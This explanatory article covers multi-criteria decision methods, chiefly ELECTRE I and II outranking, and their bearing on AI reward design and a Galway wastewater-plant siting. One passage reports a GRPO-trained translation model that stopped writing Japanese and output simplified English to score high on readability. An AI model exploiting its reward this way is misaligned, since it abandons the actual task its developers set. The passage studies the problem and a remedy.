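# Outranking and other decision methods that allow incomparability, and their use in designing AI objectives

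## Several objectives without a common scale

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the branch of operations research (the mathematical study of planning and decisions) that studies choices with several objectives. For example, a planner may have to choose between a cheap road through a wetland and an expensive one around it, neither of which is best on every objective. Analysts usually give each objective a weight, multiply each option's scores by the weights, and rank the options by their totals. Outranking methods, which researchers in France began to develop in the 1960s, instead compare options two at a time and may leave a pair unranked.

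Developers of AI systems have the same problem. They want an assistant to be helpful, safe, honest and cheap to run, but these aims often conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Most training methods encode that decision in a single number.

### Adding up the scores

Suppose a developer has three versions of an AI assistant (the alternatives), and reviewers score each from 0 to 10 on four criteria. A higher score is always better, so a version that scores 7 on "low cost" is cheaper to run than one that scores 6.

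| | Helpfulness | Safety | Honesty | Low cost | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| X | 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Y | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 |

For X the sum is 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.6, and Y wins narrowly. The general formula, as Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, write it, is

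$$v(a) = \sum_j w_j v_j(a)$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value of alternative $a$ on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. The whole expression is a value function: it turns an alternative into one number, and the better alternative is the one with the larger number.

X is five points behind Y on safety, which puts it 1.5 behind in the total. Its leads on the other three criteria make up 1.3 of that. One more point of helpfulness would put X ahead, at 6.9. Making up for a loss on one criterion with a gain on another is called compensation, and the weighted sum allows it without limit. An assistant that scored 0 on safety and 10 on everything else would total 7.0 and rank above Y. In a non-compensatory method, no gain on other criteria, however large, can make up for certain losses.

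The British government's handbook *Multi-criteria analysis* says that most public decisions admit trade-offs of this kind, with possible exceptions where ethical issues are central. It also warns that non-compensatory methods are generally not very good at telling real options apart. However, it allows scores to be added only if people can judge an option on one criterion without knowing how it does on the others. For example, diners can usually choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine may depend on the dish. The condition can also fail when one score is so bad that nothing else makes up for it. The handbook then suggests excluding such options before adding scores, or multiplying scores instead, so that one low score drags down the result.

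### Doubling a scale

If the reviewers score helpfulness out of 20 instead of 10, the helpfulness scores become 18, 12 and 10, although the assistants and the reviewers' opinions of them haven't changed. With the old weights, X now totals 9.3, Y 8.6 and Z 7.2, so X moves ahead of Y.

Analysts who work with value functions would say that the developer forgot to change the weight. Morton and Fasolo describe weights as "exchange rates" that bring the separate scores to a common scale. On this view, a weight has meaning only for a particular scale and has to change when that scale does. A helpfulness point is now worth half as much, so its weight should fall from 0.3 to 0.15, which returns the totals to 6.6, 6.8 and 5.7. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) similarly defines a trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another.

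The answer is correct, but it demands a lot of whoever sets the weights. Morton and Fasolo regard questions such as "how important is safety compared with cost?" as meaningless and refuse to answer them, though they are the natural questions to ask. A weight also has to reflect how far the alternatives differ. In the handbook's example, a buyer has a shortlist of five cars that differ in price by only £200. Price should then get a low weight, even if the buyer thinks it very important in general. Swing weighting, the method the handbook recommends, therefore asks people to compare the step from the worst to the best option on one criterion with the same step on another.

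Rescaling the criteria without adjusting the weights changes which of the three assistants leads. It is common practice to rescale every criterion so that the worst of the three scores 0 and the best scores 100. If the weights stay at 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, X now gets 70 and Y gets 47.5. A one-point difference in running cost has become 100 points, the same as the five-point gap in safety. Weights of roughly 0.36, 0.45, 0.12 and 0.06 would keep the original exchange rates, and with those Y leads again, by about 61 to 55.

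People often make this mistake. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who do not know the mathematics set weights by importance alone. Swing weighting helps, but Morton and Fasolo, reviewing the experiments, find that people who use it still adjust too little for the range. They also describe a splitting bias, in which people tend to give a criterion more total weight when it is split in two. A developer who replaced "helpfulness" with "accuracy" and "clarity" would probably, unintentionally, choose a more helpful but less safe option.

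A weighted sum can always be made consistent if somebody can supply the exchange rates between the objectives. It is harder to say whether such a rate exists between safety and helpfulness.

### Pairs that nobody can rank

Comparing Y with Z in the table requires no exchange rate between criteria, because Y is at least as good as Z on every criterion and better on three. Y therefore dominates Z, and no choice of positive weights or rescaling can reverse that. X is worst on safety and best on the rest, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by Y or Z.

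Write $a \succeq b$ for "$a$ is at least as good as $b$". Two properties of this relation matter for everything that follows:

- Completeness: for every pair, $a \succeq b$ or $b \succeq a$ (or both).
- Transitivity: if $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq c$, then $a \succeq c$.

A preorder is a transitive ordering in which every alternative is at least as good as itself and some pairs may be incomparable. "At least as good on every criterion" is a preorder, and on the three assistants it puts Y above Z and leaves X incomparable to both. A total score cannot leave a pair incomparable, since of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) points out that the typical approach assumes from the start that a number for each alternative reproduces the preferences, and therefore that every pair is comparable.

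If both $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq a$ hold, the two options are equally good, and the judgement is called indifference. If neither holds, the options are incomparable. In both cases, a person asked to choose puts neither option first, so philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell the cases apart.

Suppose engineers cut X's running costs, raising its low-cost score from 7 to 8 and its total to 6.8, the same as Y's. Suppose also that a panel of reviewers prefers neither. The reviewers may think the two are equal, or they may have no rate at which to exchange safety for helpfulness. We can test this by raising the cheaper X's honesty score from 8 to 8.1 and asking again. Anyone who thought the two were exactly equal must now prefer X, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. Reviewers who still prefer neither therefore did not think the two were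 equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the best-known case, which comes from Joseph Raz. A person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist finds neither better, and still finds neither better when the legal career is slightly improved. The entry traces the argument, as applied to preferences, back to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce credited a version of it to Howard Raiffa. Raiffa later wrote the standard work on value functions with Ralph Keeney.

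Raleigh argues in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the test proves less than its users often suppose. The step from "equal to Y" to "a better X beats Y" relies on transitivity. If we keep the reviewers' answers but assume completeness instead, X and Y must be equal, because neither is better, and transitivity fails. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people do violate transitivity in such cases. The test therefore shows only that a person who gives those answers cannot satisfy both completeness and transitivity, and deciding which one to drop requires a separate argument.

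Some philosophers instead hold that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to another. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Others think one option is better but people don't know which.

That last reading matters most in practice, because it gives a reason to find out more. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests that incomparability might come from information missing at the time of the assessment. If another month of safety tests would settle the choice between X and Y, the developer should run the tests. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that some choices would stay hard even with more information. His example is Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother.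 Even exact forecasts of what each course would achieve would not tell him how to trade one off against the other.

An analyst may also lack information about someone's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke imagine an analyst who knows only that a person prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scoring (0, 4, 0), and that a criterion on which both options score the same doesn't affect the preference. The analyst can infer that the person prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not which of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) they prefer. The analyst can't compare the second pair because they don't know enough about the person's preferences, and asking more questions might resolve this.

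They might also get unstable answers. In one experiment that Cailloux and Destercke describe, 104 people chose between cleaning a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and cleaning it partially for $250,000 a year, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people stated what figure would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete one. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence that people lack settled preferences between some pairs of options. But people may have settled preferences that one of the two procedures distorts.

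### One number in training

In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by reward. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model gives each answer a number, called the scalar reward, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from human judgement, developers encode people's preferences in a reward function and adjust the model to maximise it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe this practice in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never say what a value is and use preferences instead.

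*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the formula already given, $\sum_k w_k r_k$, as the standard approach to several rewards, with one term for each. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's developers added a separately weighted reward for length to rewards for verifiable answers and scores from a learned reward model.

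Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, adds up the rewards of each answer, subtracts the average for the group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that doubling or otherwise rescaling one reward can change which answer the algorithm favours, and that rewards with a larger spread dominate. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the training signal of about 0.2 and 0.98.

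They then trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more, so it dominated training. The average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

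Their remedy divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. Accuracy then held at 0.66 and readability at 0.69, and a judge model preferred the result to the untrained model's translations 69% of the time, against 36% for ordinary GRPO. The division puts the rewards in the same units, but it doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. If a group of answers hardly differs in safety, the division magnifies those small differences until they count as much as large ones in helpfulness, which repeats the car buyer's mistake. Researchers are still working on the scaling. *CorrGRPO* (September 2026) keeps the summed reward and changes only what the algorithm divides it by.

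Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a weighted sum treats safety and legality as exchangeable for helpfulness, so a high score on one objective can "numerically mask a critical violation" on another. They call this value flattening. In their pilot test of four models on 91 difficult prompts, only 13.7% of the responses recognised and properly handled the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity in the request. But the pilot didn't compare models trained on different kinds of reward, so it cannot show that the scalar reward caused the failures. Wang objects to any single reward function because it assumes that every pair of options can be compared. A system that only maximises such a function therefore cannot recognise that two options are incomparable. He thinks listing the undominated options doesn't help either, because X and Y would both be on the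 list whether they were equal, incomparable or clearly ranked.

The objection about completeness applies to every scalar reward, while the objection about compensation applies to weighted sums. A developer could meet the second objection and still use a scalar. For example, a reward that drops to zero whenever safety falls below 5 is a single number, but no amount of helpfulness can compensate for the low safety.

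Outranking methods can let a bad score on one criterion stop an option from ranking above another, and they can leave a pair of options unranked. Analysts have used them on real decisions for decades. The methods require thresholds as well as weights, and *Multi-criteria analysis* calls some of their definitions "rather arbitrary". What could outranking methods add to the design of AI objectives, and would it be worth the extra judgements?

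## ELECTRE I, the first outranking method

The first outranking method grew out of a commercial problem, how firms should choose new products or activities to develop. In the mid-1960s the French consultancy SEMA helped firms make this choice with a procedure called MARSAN. *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples* (Roy, 1968) reprints MARSAN's list of 49 points of view for judging each candidate, such as the expected profit margin, the stability of demand in a recession and the difficulty of copying the product. Most could be rated only in words, on a scale such as "bad" to "very good".

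MARSAN turned the words into numbers and computed a weighted sum. Bouyssou and Vanderpooten (2019), in *Bernard Roy*, describe two problems with this. Small advantages on several points could make up for a major weakness on another, which seemed wrong to the people using it. The numbers chosen for the words were more or less arbitrary but had a large effect on the result. Suppose five ratings run from −2 for "bad" to 2 for "very good", with "average" at 0, and two points of view have equal weight. A product rated "very good" and "bad" then ties with one rated "average" on both. If "very good" counts as 3 instead, the first product wins, even though both products' ratings are the same as before.

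SEMA turned to Bernard Roy, a mathematician who ran its scientific group. He devised a replacement in 1965 and presented it in Rome that July, as Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2005) recount in *Electre Methods*. The method became widely known only with the 1968 article. The name ELECTRE abbreviates the French for "elimination and choice expressing reality" and helped to promote the method. The "I" was added once the method had successors.

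Roy wanted only to find good grounds for discarding as many candidate products as possible, since a firm could not study every one closely. Choosing among the remaining products would take further analysis.

### Two tests for every pair

With 49 criteria, one product seldom dominates another, so a rule that requires all criteria to agree leaves most pairs unranked. Roy therefore also accepted the claim "$a$ is at least as good as $b$" for some pairs on which the criteria disagree, under two conditions that resemble a vote with a right of veto. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* gives both conditions.

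The first test adds up the support for the claim. If the weights sum to 1, the concordance index is

$$c(a,b) = \sum_{j:\; g_j(a)\, \ge\, g_j(b)} w_j$$

where $g_j(a)$ is the score of $a$ on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. A criterion gives the claim its whole weight if $a$ scores at least as high as $b$, and nothing otherwise. The claim passes if the index reaches a chosen concordance level, which works like the qualified majority in a parliament. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy say that the level usually lies between 0.5 and 1 minus the smallest weight.

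The second test looks at the criteria that oppose the claim. A criterion may have a veto threshold $t_j$, and the claim fails if $b$ leads by more than that:

$$g_j(b) - g_j(a) > t_j$$

If the claim passes both tests, $a$ outranks $b$. Suppose the developer with three versions of an assistant keeps the weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for honesty and 0.2 for low cost. The developer sets the concordance level at 0.6 and gives safety a veto threshold of 4.

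| Claim | Criteria in favour | Concordance | Points behind on safety | Outranks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at least as good as Y | helpfulness, honesty, low cost | 0.7 | 5 | No (veto) |
| Y at least as good as X | safety | 0.3 | 0 | No |
| X at least as good as Z | helpfulness, honesty, low cost | 0.7 | 3 | Yes |
| Z at least as good as X | safety | 0.3 | 0 | No |
| Y at least as good as Z | all four | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
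| Z at least as good as Y | low cost (a tie) | 0.2 | 2 | No |

X has 0.7 of the votes against Y, but it is five points behind on safety, so the veto blocks the claim that X outranks Y. Y has only 0.3 of the votes against X, too few to outrank it, so the two are incomparable. X outranks Z, which is only three points ahead of it on safety. Dominance alone left that pair unranked.

A concordance level of 1, or a veto threshold of 0 on every criterion, brings back the unanimity rule. Lowering the level or raising the thresholds lets the method rank more pairs, and Bouyssou describes the result as richer but somewhat riskier.

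If two alternatives outrank each other, ELECTRE I treats them as equally good. It therefore distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Wang complained that a list of undominated options cannot do this. But the distinction depends partly on the settings. Suppose one assistant is slightly ahead on helpfulness and honesty, another is slightly ahead on safety and cost, and each has 0.5 of the votes. The method treats them as incomparable at a concordance level of 0.6 and as equally good at 0.5, even though no reviewer has changed their mind. So ELECTRE I can leave a pair unranked even if no one found the pair hard to compare.

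In the 1968 version of the second test, Roy instead divided the largest gap on any opposing criterion by the length of the longest scale and applied one limit to all criteria. In his worked example, three scales ran from 0 to 20 and two from 4 to 16, so the largest possible result on the two shorter scales was 0.6. For the three assistants, a limit of 0.4 gives the same result as the safety veto, but it would also let a five-point gap in running cost block a claim.

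This version requires someone to judge whether a step on one criterion is larger than a step on another. Raymond Bisdorff, a former doctoral student of Roy's, calls that very debatable in ROADEF's *Numéro spécial dédié à Bernard Roy* (2019), a memorial issue from the French operations research society. He thinks it contradicts the simplicity Roy was aiming for. The table above follows a later version, unofficially called ELECTRE Iv, which gave criteria their own veto thresholds.

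### From pairs to a shortlist

The outranking relation is only a list of pairs, and the firm still has to know which products to study. Roy drew each alternative as a point, with an arrow to every alternative it outranks, and looked for a set with two properties:

- For every alternative outside the set, some member of the set outranks it.
- No member of the set outranks another member.

Graph theorists call this a kernel. If the arrows never form a cycle, there is exactly one kernel, and it is easy to find by keeping every alternative that nothing outranks, discarding everything those alternatives outrank, and repeating with whatever is left. Here X and Y both have arrows to Z and nothing has an arrow to X or Y, so the kernel is X and Y.

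Without the veto, X outranks Y as well as Z, and the kernel is X alone. The weighted sum had put Y first, by 6.8 to 6.6. X wins the vote because the veto is the only part of ELECTRE I that depends on the size of a lead. Y's five-point lead on safety gives it 0.3 of the votes, as would a lead of a tenth of a point.

Even with the veto, X stays on the shortlist, because the veto only stops X from eliminating Y. To eliminate X, Y would need 0.6 of the votes, and safety carries only 0.3. A veto threshold also compares an alternative only with its rivals, so it would not apply if all three assistants scored 0 on safety. A developer who wants to exclude every assistant below some level of safety needs to set a separate minimum score.

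The shortlist can contain weak alternatives for another reason. Suppose we replace Y with an assistant W that scores 4 on helpfulness, 8 on safety, 5 on honesty and 5 on low cost. X still outranks Z, and Z outranks W with 0.7 of the votes and a safety gap of only two. But X does not outrank W, because the safety gap of five triggers the veto, so the relation is not transitive. The kernel is X and W, because X eliminates Z and only Z outranked W. Yet W has the lowest weighted sum of the three, 5.6 against 5.7 for Z and 6.6 for X. Being in the kernel means only that no other member outranks the alternative, which is weaker than a recommendation to choose it.

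The arrows can also form a loop, which graph theorists call a circuit. Suppose three criteria have equal weight and rank three products in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A is ahead of B on two of the three criteria, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two. At a concordance level of 0.6, each product outranks the next, as in the voting cycles that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. There is no kernel, because a set containing only A would leave out C, which A doesn't outrank, and adding C would put A in the same set as a product that outranks it.

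Roy solved this by replacing the circuit with a single imaginary product. It outranks every product that any member of the circuit outranks, and any product that outranks a member also outranks it. The analyst can choose among the members immediately or later. Once every circuit has been replaced, there is exactly one kernel. Roy expected circuits to be rare. But replacing one treats its members as equally good, even though each may have lost to another by a clear majority. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy accept that this is open to criticism, and a later version, ELECTRE IS, handles circuits differently.

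Sometimes the kernel is too large to be useful. Roy took this as a sign that the criteria conflict too strongly for the thresholds chosen, and he suggested relaxing one or both. In his example with six products, a concordance level of 0.70 and a discordance limit of 0.50 gave a kernel of one product, which outranked all the others, and making either threshold stricter added a second product to the kernel. SEMA's computer program could try five pairs of thresholds on about 25 products and 50 criteria in roughly a minute.

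However, relaxing thresholds to get a shorter list can remove an objection that still holds. If the developer raises the safety threshold from 4 to 5, X eliminates Y and the choice is settled. But the developer introduced the veto because a five-point gap in safety seemed too large to ignore. Unless there is some new reason to think the gap is acceptable, that objection still applies.

### Votes instead of exchange rates

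When the reviewers scored helpfulness out of 20 instead of 10 and kept the old weights, X moved ahead of Y in the weighted sum. In ELECTRE I, the new scores of 18, 12 and 10 don't change any of the six concordance indices in the table, because X is still the most helpful and Z the least. Any other rescaling that keeps the order would also leave the indices unchanged, even if it stretched some parts of the scale more than others.

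Vetoes do depend on the scale. If the reviewers doubled the safety scale, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 4 to 8. Otherwise X, which would then be six points behind Z, would no longer outrank it. The mistake people make with weighted sums is therefore still possible, but it can affect only the vetoes.

The concordance indices are stable because the method never multiplies a weight by a score. Its weights are therefore not exchange rates, and Bouyssou interprets them as a "number of votes". They affect the result only by determining which groups of criteria can together reach the concordance level. With the developer's weights and a level of 0.6, helpfulness and safety are the only pair that can reach it, but any three criteria can as well.

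Many sets of weights produce the same winning groups. For example, the developer could change the weight on helpfulness to 0.35 and on safety to 0.25. The weighted sum would then put X ahead of Y, by 6.9 to 6.7. The winning groups in ELECTRE I would stay the same, so the kernel would still be X and Y.

Roy also pointed out that an analyst can split a criterion into several without making the index inconsistent, as long as the new weights add up to the original weight. The splitting bias can still occur because people tend not to meet that condition.

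Ignoring the size of a lead has a disadvantage too. X is ahead of Y by only one point each on honesty and cost, but each lead earns a full 0.2 of the votes. If those scores were uncertain by a point either way, much of X's majority could come from noise. Later ELECTRE methods add thresholds below which a difference doesn't count. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy now regard ELECTRE I as mainly useful for teaching, partly because real data are nearly always imprecise.

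### Setting the votes and vetoes

Morton and Fasolo refuse to answer how important safety is compared with cost, but the question makes more sense when the weights are votes. Even so, Bouyssou recommends asking people to compare imaginary but realistic alternatives, so that the weights come from judgements about whole options.

For example, the developer could describe two assistants to a panel. The first is a little more helpful and a little safer, while the second is a little more honest and a little cheaper. The differences have to be small enough that nobody would think of a veto. Suppose the panel agrees that the first is at least as good as the second, but not the other way round. Helpfulness and safety together must then reach the concordance level, and honesty and cost together must fall short of it:

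$$w_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{safe}} \ge s, \qquad w_{\text{honest}} + w_{\text{cost}} < s$$

Here $s$ is the concordance level. Each further question of this kind adds inequalities. They rarely determine a single set of weights, and Bouyssou does not think they need to. The analyst checks whether the recommendation holds for all weights and concordance levels that satisfy the inequalities.

The questions about vetoes use more extreme alternatives. The developer asks the panel to compare two assistants. The first is better on helpfulness, honesty and cost but has one of the worst safety scores, while the second has one of the best. If the panel still accepts that the first is at least as good as the second, safety needs no veto. Otherwise, the developer narrows the safety gap step by step until the panel agrees. If the panel refuses at a gap of five points and agrees at four, its answers support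 a veto threshold of four points or slightly more.

The acceptable gap may also vary along the scale. A panel might accept a fall in safety from 9 to 5 but not from 5 to 1, in which case the threshold can depend on the score. Bouyssou points out that numbers aren't necessary here, because the analyst could list the pairs of safety levels that are too far apart.

In every form, someone has to decide what counts as a large difference. With ELECTRE I, that person doesn't have to say how much helpfulness would make up for five points of safety, but does have to say whether a large majority of the other criteria should be able to override a gap of that size. The second question is easier because it needs only a yes or no. In this example, the answer also matters more than any of the weights, because it alone determines whether Y stays on the shortlist. It also creates an abrupt cutoff, since the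 veto has no effect at a gap of 4.0 points and blocks the claim completely at 4.1.

### Preferences that take shape during the analysis

Bouyssou thinks it usually makes little sense to search for "true" values of the weights and thresholds, such as the threshold of 4 used here. The decision maker is often a remote body such as a state or a firm, and a real person's preferences may be only partly formed. Bouyssou treats the two tests as a convention that helps people organise their judgements.

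Roy built a general view of decision aid on this idea. In *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), he distinguishes three paths: describing what is already there, deriving prescriptions from axioms, and constructing working hypotheses that can support a recommendation. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), a survey that Roy co-wrote, follows the third path. On this account, the analyst need not assume that the decision maker has stable and complete preferences before the analysis starts, or that an optimal decision exists and could be found with enough time and money. The analyst's questions may lead the decision maker to revise their preferences, and the two build the model together.

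The results for the three assistants are then conditional. At any concordance level between 0.5 and 0.7, the developer keeps both X and Y if a five-point gap in safety is large enough for a veto, and only X if it isn't, discarding Z either way. At a higher level, X and Y both stay regardless of the veto decision. The developer learns that the result depends on one judgement about safety but not on most of the settings.

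*From decision theory to decision aiding methodology* (Tsoukiàs, 2003) illustrates the constructive approach with a patient who has several possible diagnoses and treatments. A conventional analyst would estimate probabilities, measure how much the patient values each outcome, and calculate the best treatment. A constructive analyst would also ask whether the list of treatments is complete and whether choosing a treatment is the real problem, since the patient might do better to take a long holiday.

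The preference reversals that Cailloux and Destercke describe give this view some support. But if questions shape preferences, two analysts who ask different questions may end up with different vetoes, and neither can point to a true value to show that the other is wrong. Checking a range of weights and thresholds doesn't solve this, because the range comes from the answers to those questions.

The constructive view, that people build their preferences during the analysis, also doesn't require an outranking method, so it isn't by itself an argument for concordance and vetoes. Tsoukiàs argues that an analyst could work constructively and end up with an ordinary optimisation, if that suits the problem the client and analyst have defined. An analyst who insisted on ELECTRE for every client would be imposing a model from outside. Roy himself, in *Two conceptions of decision aiding* (2010), treats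 the constructive conception and the more conventional positivist one as compatible.

### When nobody is there to choose

ELECTRE I stops at a shortlist because Roy expected someone to continue from there. In practice that person can be hard to identify, and Bouyssou and Vanderpooten write that "there may be no real decision maker". Someone still has to act on the result. Tsoukiàs says that clients should understand a recommendation and feel that it is theirs, and that people won't implement one they don't see as legitimate.

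If the three assistants are versions that a company might release, its staff can discuss X and Y and pick one. But suppose an AI system is itself using the method to compare three draft answers to a user's question, X, Y and Z, with the scores in the table. The method leaves it with two drafts, X and Y, and it still has to send an answer.

It could show the user both. That works if the user has time and is the right person to decide, but the safety score may reflect a risk to somebody else. It could also look for more information, which would help if the scores were uncertain, but not if they are accurate and the panel refuses to let other advantages outweigh a five-point gap in safety.

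Otherwise the developer has to supply a rule in advance. Choosing the safest draft on the shortlist gives Y. Choosing the draft with more votes gives X, which makes the veto pointless in this case. Returning to the weighted sum gives Y by 0.2 points and reintroduces the exchange rates, though only for drafts the outranking relation could not separate. Choosing at random sends X half the time. Training with a scalar reward raises the same difficulty.

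A default rule is legitimate if the people responsible for the system have agreed to it, but it departs from the process Roy had in mind. His decision maker could look at the shortlist, object to it and change a threshold. A panel that sets vetoes for an AI system judges hypothetical assistants, and the system then applies the panel's answers to cases it has never seen. Developers could restore some of this feedback by recording cases where two drafts were incomparable and showing the panel a sample. If its members kept choosing the more helpful draft despite a five-point gap in safety, the developer would have a reason to raise the threshold.

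## Siting a wastewater plant in Ireland with ELECTRE II

ELECTRE I produces only a shortlist, but planners often need a full ranking, for example to know which site to try next if a court blocks the best one. ELECTRE II, which Roy and P. Bertier described in 1971, also compares alternatives in pairs but then uses the results to rank them.

ELECTRE II was applied to the siting of a sewage treatment plant that Galway, a fast-growing city on the west coast of Ireland, needed in the 1990s. *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods* (Wang and Triantaphyllou, 2008) tests the method on data from a book chapter by Rogers, Bruen and Maystre. The paper labels the five sites A1 to A5 and the seven criteria C1 to C7, without naming them.

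The real decision caused a bitter dispute. The city council chose Mutton Island, a roosting place for more than 1,000 birds about a kilometre offshore. According to Siggins's *Troubled waters surround Mutton Island facility*, the European Commission expected serious environmental damage and in October 1995 withdrew approval for funding that would have covered 85% of the cost. The environment minister, Brendan Howlin, went ahead anyway, and told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1996), that the island was environmentally the best site. The city built the plant there. Afloat's *Galway's Controversial Mutton Island Treatment Plant To Be Gradually Phased Down* (2026) describes a draft strategy under which a new plant to the east would eventually take over part of its load. The sites in the data are unnamed, so it isn't clear whether ELECTRE II favoured the island.

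### From pairs to a ranking

Higher scores are better on every criterion.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.078 | 0.118 | 0.157 | 0.314 | 0.235 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A2 dominates A3 and A4. A5 is the best site on C5 and C7 but the worst on C2, where it is four points behind A2.

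The method computes concordance as ELECTRE I does. All five sites tie on C4, so every claim that one site is at least as good as another starts with 0.314 of the votes. To measure the opposition to a claim, the method takes the largest lead that $b$ has over $a$ on any criterion and divides it by $\delta$, the largest difference between any two sites on any criterion:

$$D(a,b) = \frac{\max_j\,[g_j(b) - g_j(a)]}{\delta}$$

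Here $\delta$ is 4, so a one-point lead gives a discordance of 0.25 and a two-point lead gives 0.50.

ELECTRE II distinguishes strong from weak outranking. With the thresholds in this example, $a$ strongly outranks $b$ if concordance is at least 0.85 and discordance is at most 0.50, or if concordance is at least 0.75 and discordance is at most 0.25. Weak outranking requires concordance of at least 0.65 and discordance of at most 0.25. In every case, concordance must also be at least as high for $a$ outranking $b$ as for $b$ outranking $a$. If $b$'s largest lead on any criterion is two points, $a$ can therefore still outrank $b$, but it needs higher concordance than if that lead were one point. If $b$ leads by three points on any criterion, even the one with the smallest weight, $a$ cannot outrank $b$.

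A2 strongly outranks A1, A3 and A4. A3 and A5 each strongly outrank A1 and A4, and A1 strongly outranks A4. There are no weak relations yet. The concordance for A5 over A2 is slightly higher than for A2 over A5 (0.765 to 0.706), but A5's four-point deficit on C2 prevents it from outranking A2. A2 is two points behind A5 on C7, and its concordance is too low to allow that deficit. So neither A2 nor A5 outranks the other, and the same is true of A3 and A5.

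The method then ranks the sites twice, in passes called distillations. The downward pass starts with the best sites. It takes every site that no remaining site strongly outranks, uses weak outranking to separate them if it can, removes those at the top and repeats. No other site outranks A2 or A5, so they share first place. A3, A1 and A4 follow in that order.

The upward pass starts from the worst and removes sites that outrank none of those remaining. It removes A4, then A1. Of the three sites left, A2 outranks A3, but A3 and A5 outrank neither of the others, so they are removed together and A2 alone ranks first.

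To combine the passes, the method ranks one site above another if the first is higher in at least one pass and lower in neither. If the two passes rank a pair of sites in opposite orders, the final ranking leaves them incomparable. The resulting order here is A2, A5, A3, A1, A4.

That did not happen here, so the final ranking is complete even though two of the pairs were incomparable when compared directly. A2 is above A5 only because A2 outranks A3 and so stays in the upward pass for one more round. A5 is also above A3 only because A2 outranks A3. If a court had ruled out A2, A5 and A3 would have tied on the remaining data, so the council couldn't have relied on the original second place to choose the next site.

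### Making the third-placed site worse

Wang and Triantaphyllou then replaced A3 with a site one point worse on every criterion, scoring (2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 1, 1). They kept the other four sites, the weights and the thresholds the same. Making an already rejected site worse should not change anyone's preference for A2 over A5.

The worsened A3 no longer outranks A1. The concordance for A3 outranking A1 falls from 0.941 to 0.588, and A1 now leads by three points on C7. A3 still outranks A4, but only weakly.

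| | Original A3 | Worse A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Downward pass | A2 = A5 > A3 > A1 > A4 | A2 = A5 > A1 = A3 > A4 |
| Upward pass | A2 > A3 = A5 > A1 > A4 | A2 = A5 > A1 = A3 > A4 |
| Final ranking | A2 > A5 > A3 > A1 > A4 | A2 = A5 > A1 = A3 > A4 |

In the new upward pass, A3 leaves in the same round as A1. A5 stays because it outranks A1, and then only A2 and A5 are left. Neither outranks the other, so they tie for first place. Deleting A3 would have the same effect.

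Wang and Triantaphyllou give a different explanation, which does not fit their own tables. They suggest that the runner-up, A5, catches up because it comes to outrank the worsened alternative, A3, as strongly as the winner does. But A5 does not outrank A3 before or after the change. A3's lead over A5 on C2 only falls from four points to three.

The tie between A2 and A5 is also misleading, because the pairwise comparison found them incomparable. They differ by four points on C2 and by two points on C1, C6 and C7. The final ranking shows them as equal only because neither of the two passes separates them. ELECTRE I treated alternatives as equally good only if each outranked the other, so it kept the distinction between equal and incomparable alternatives that ELECTRE II loses here.

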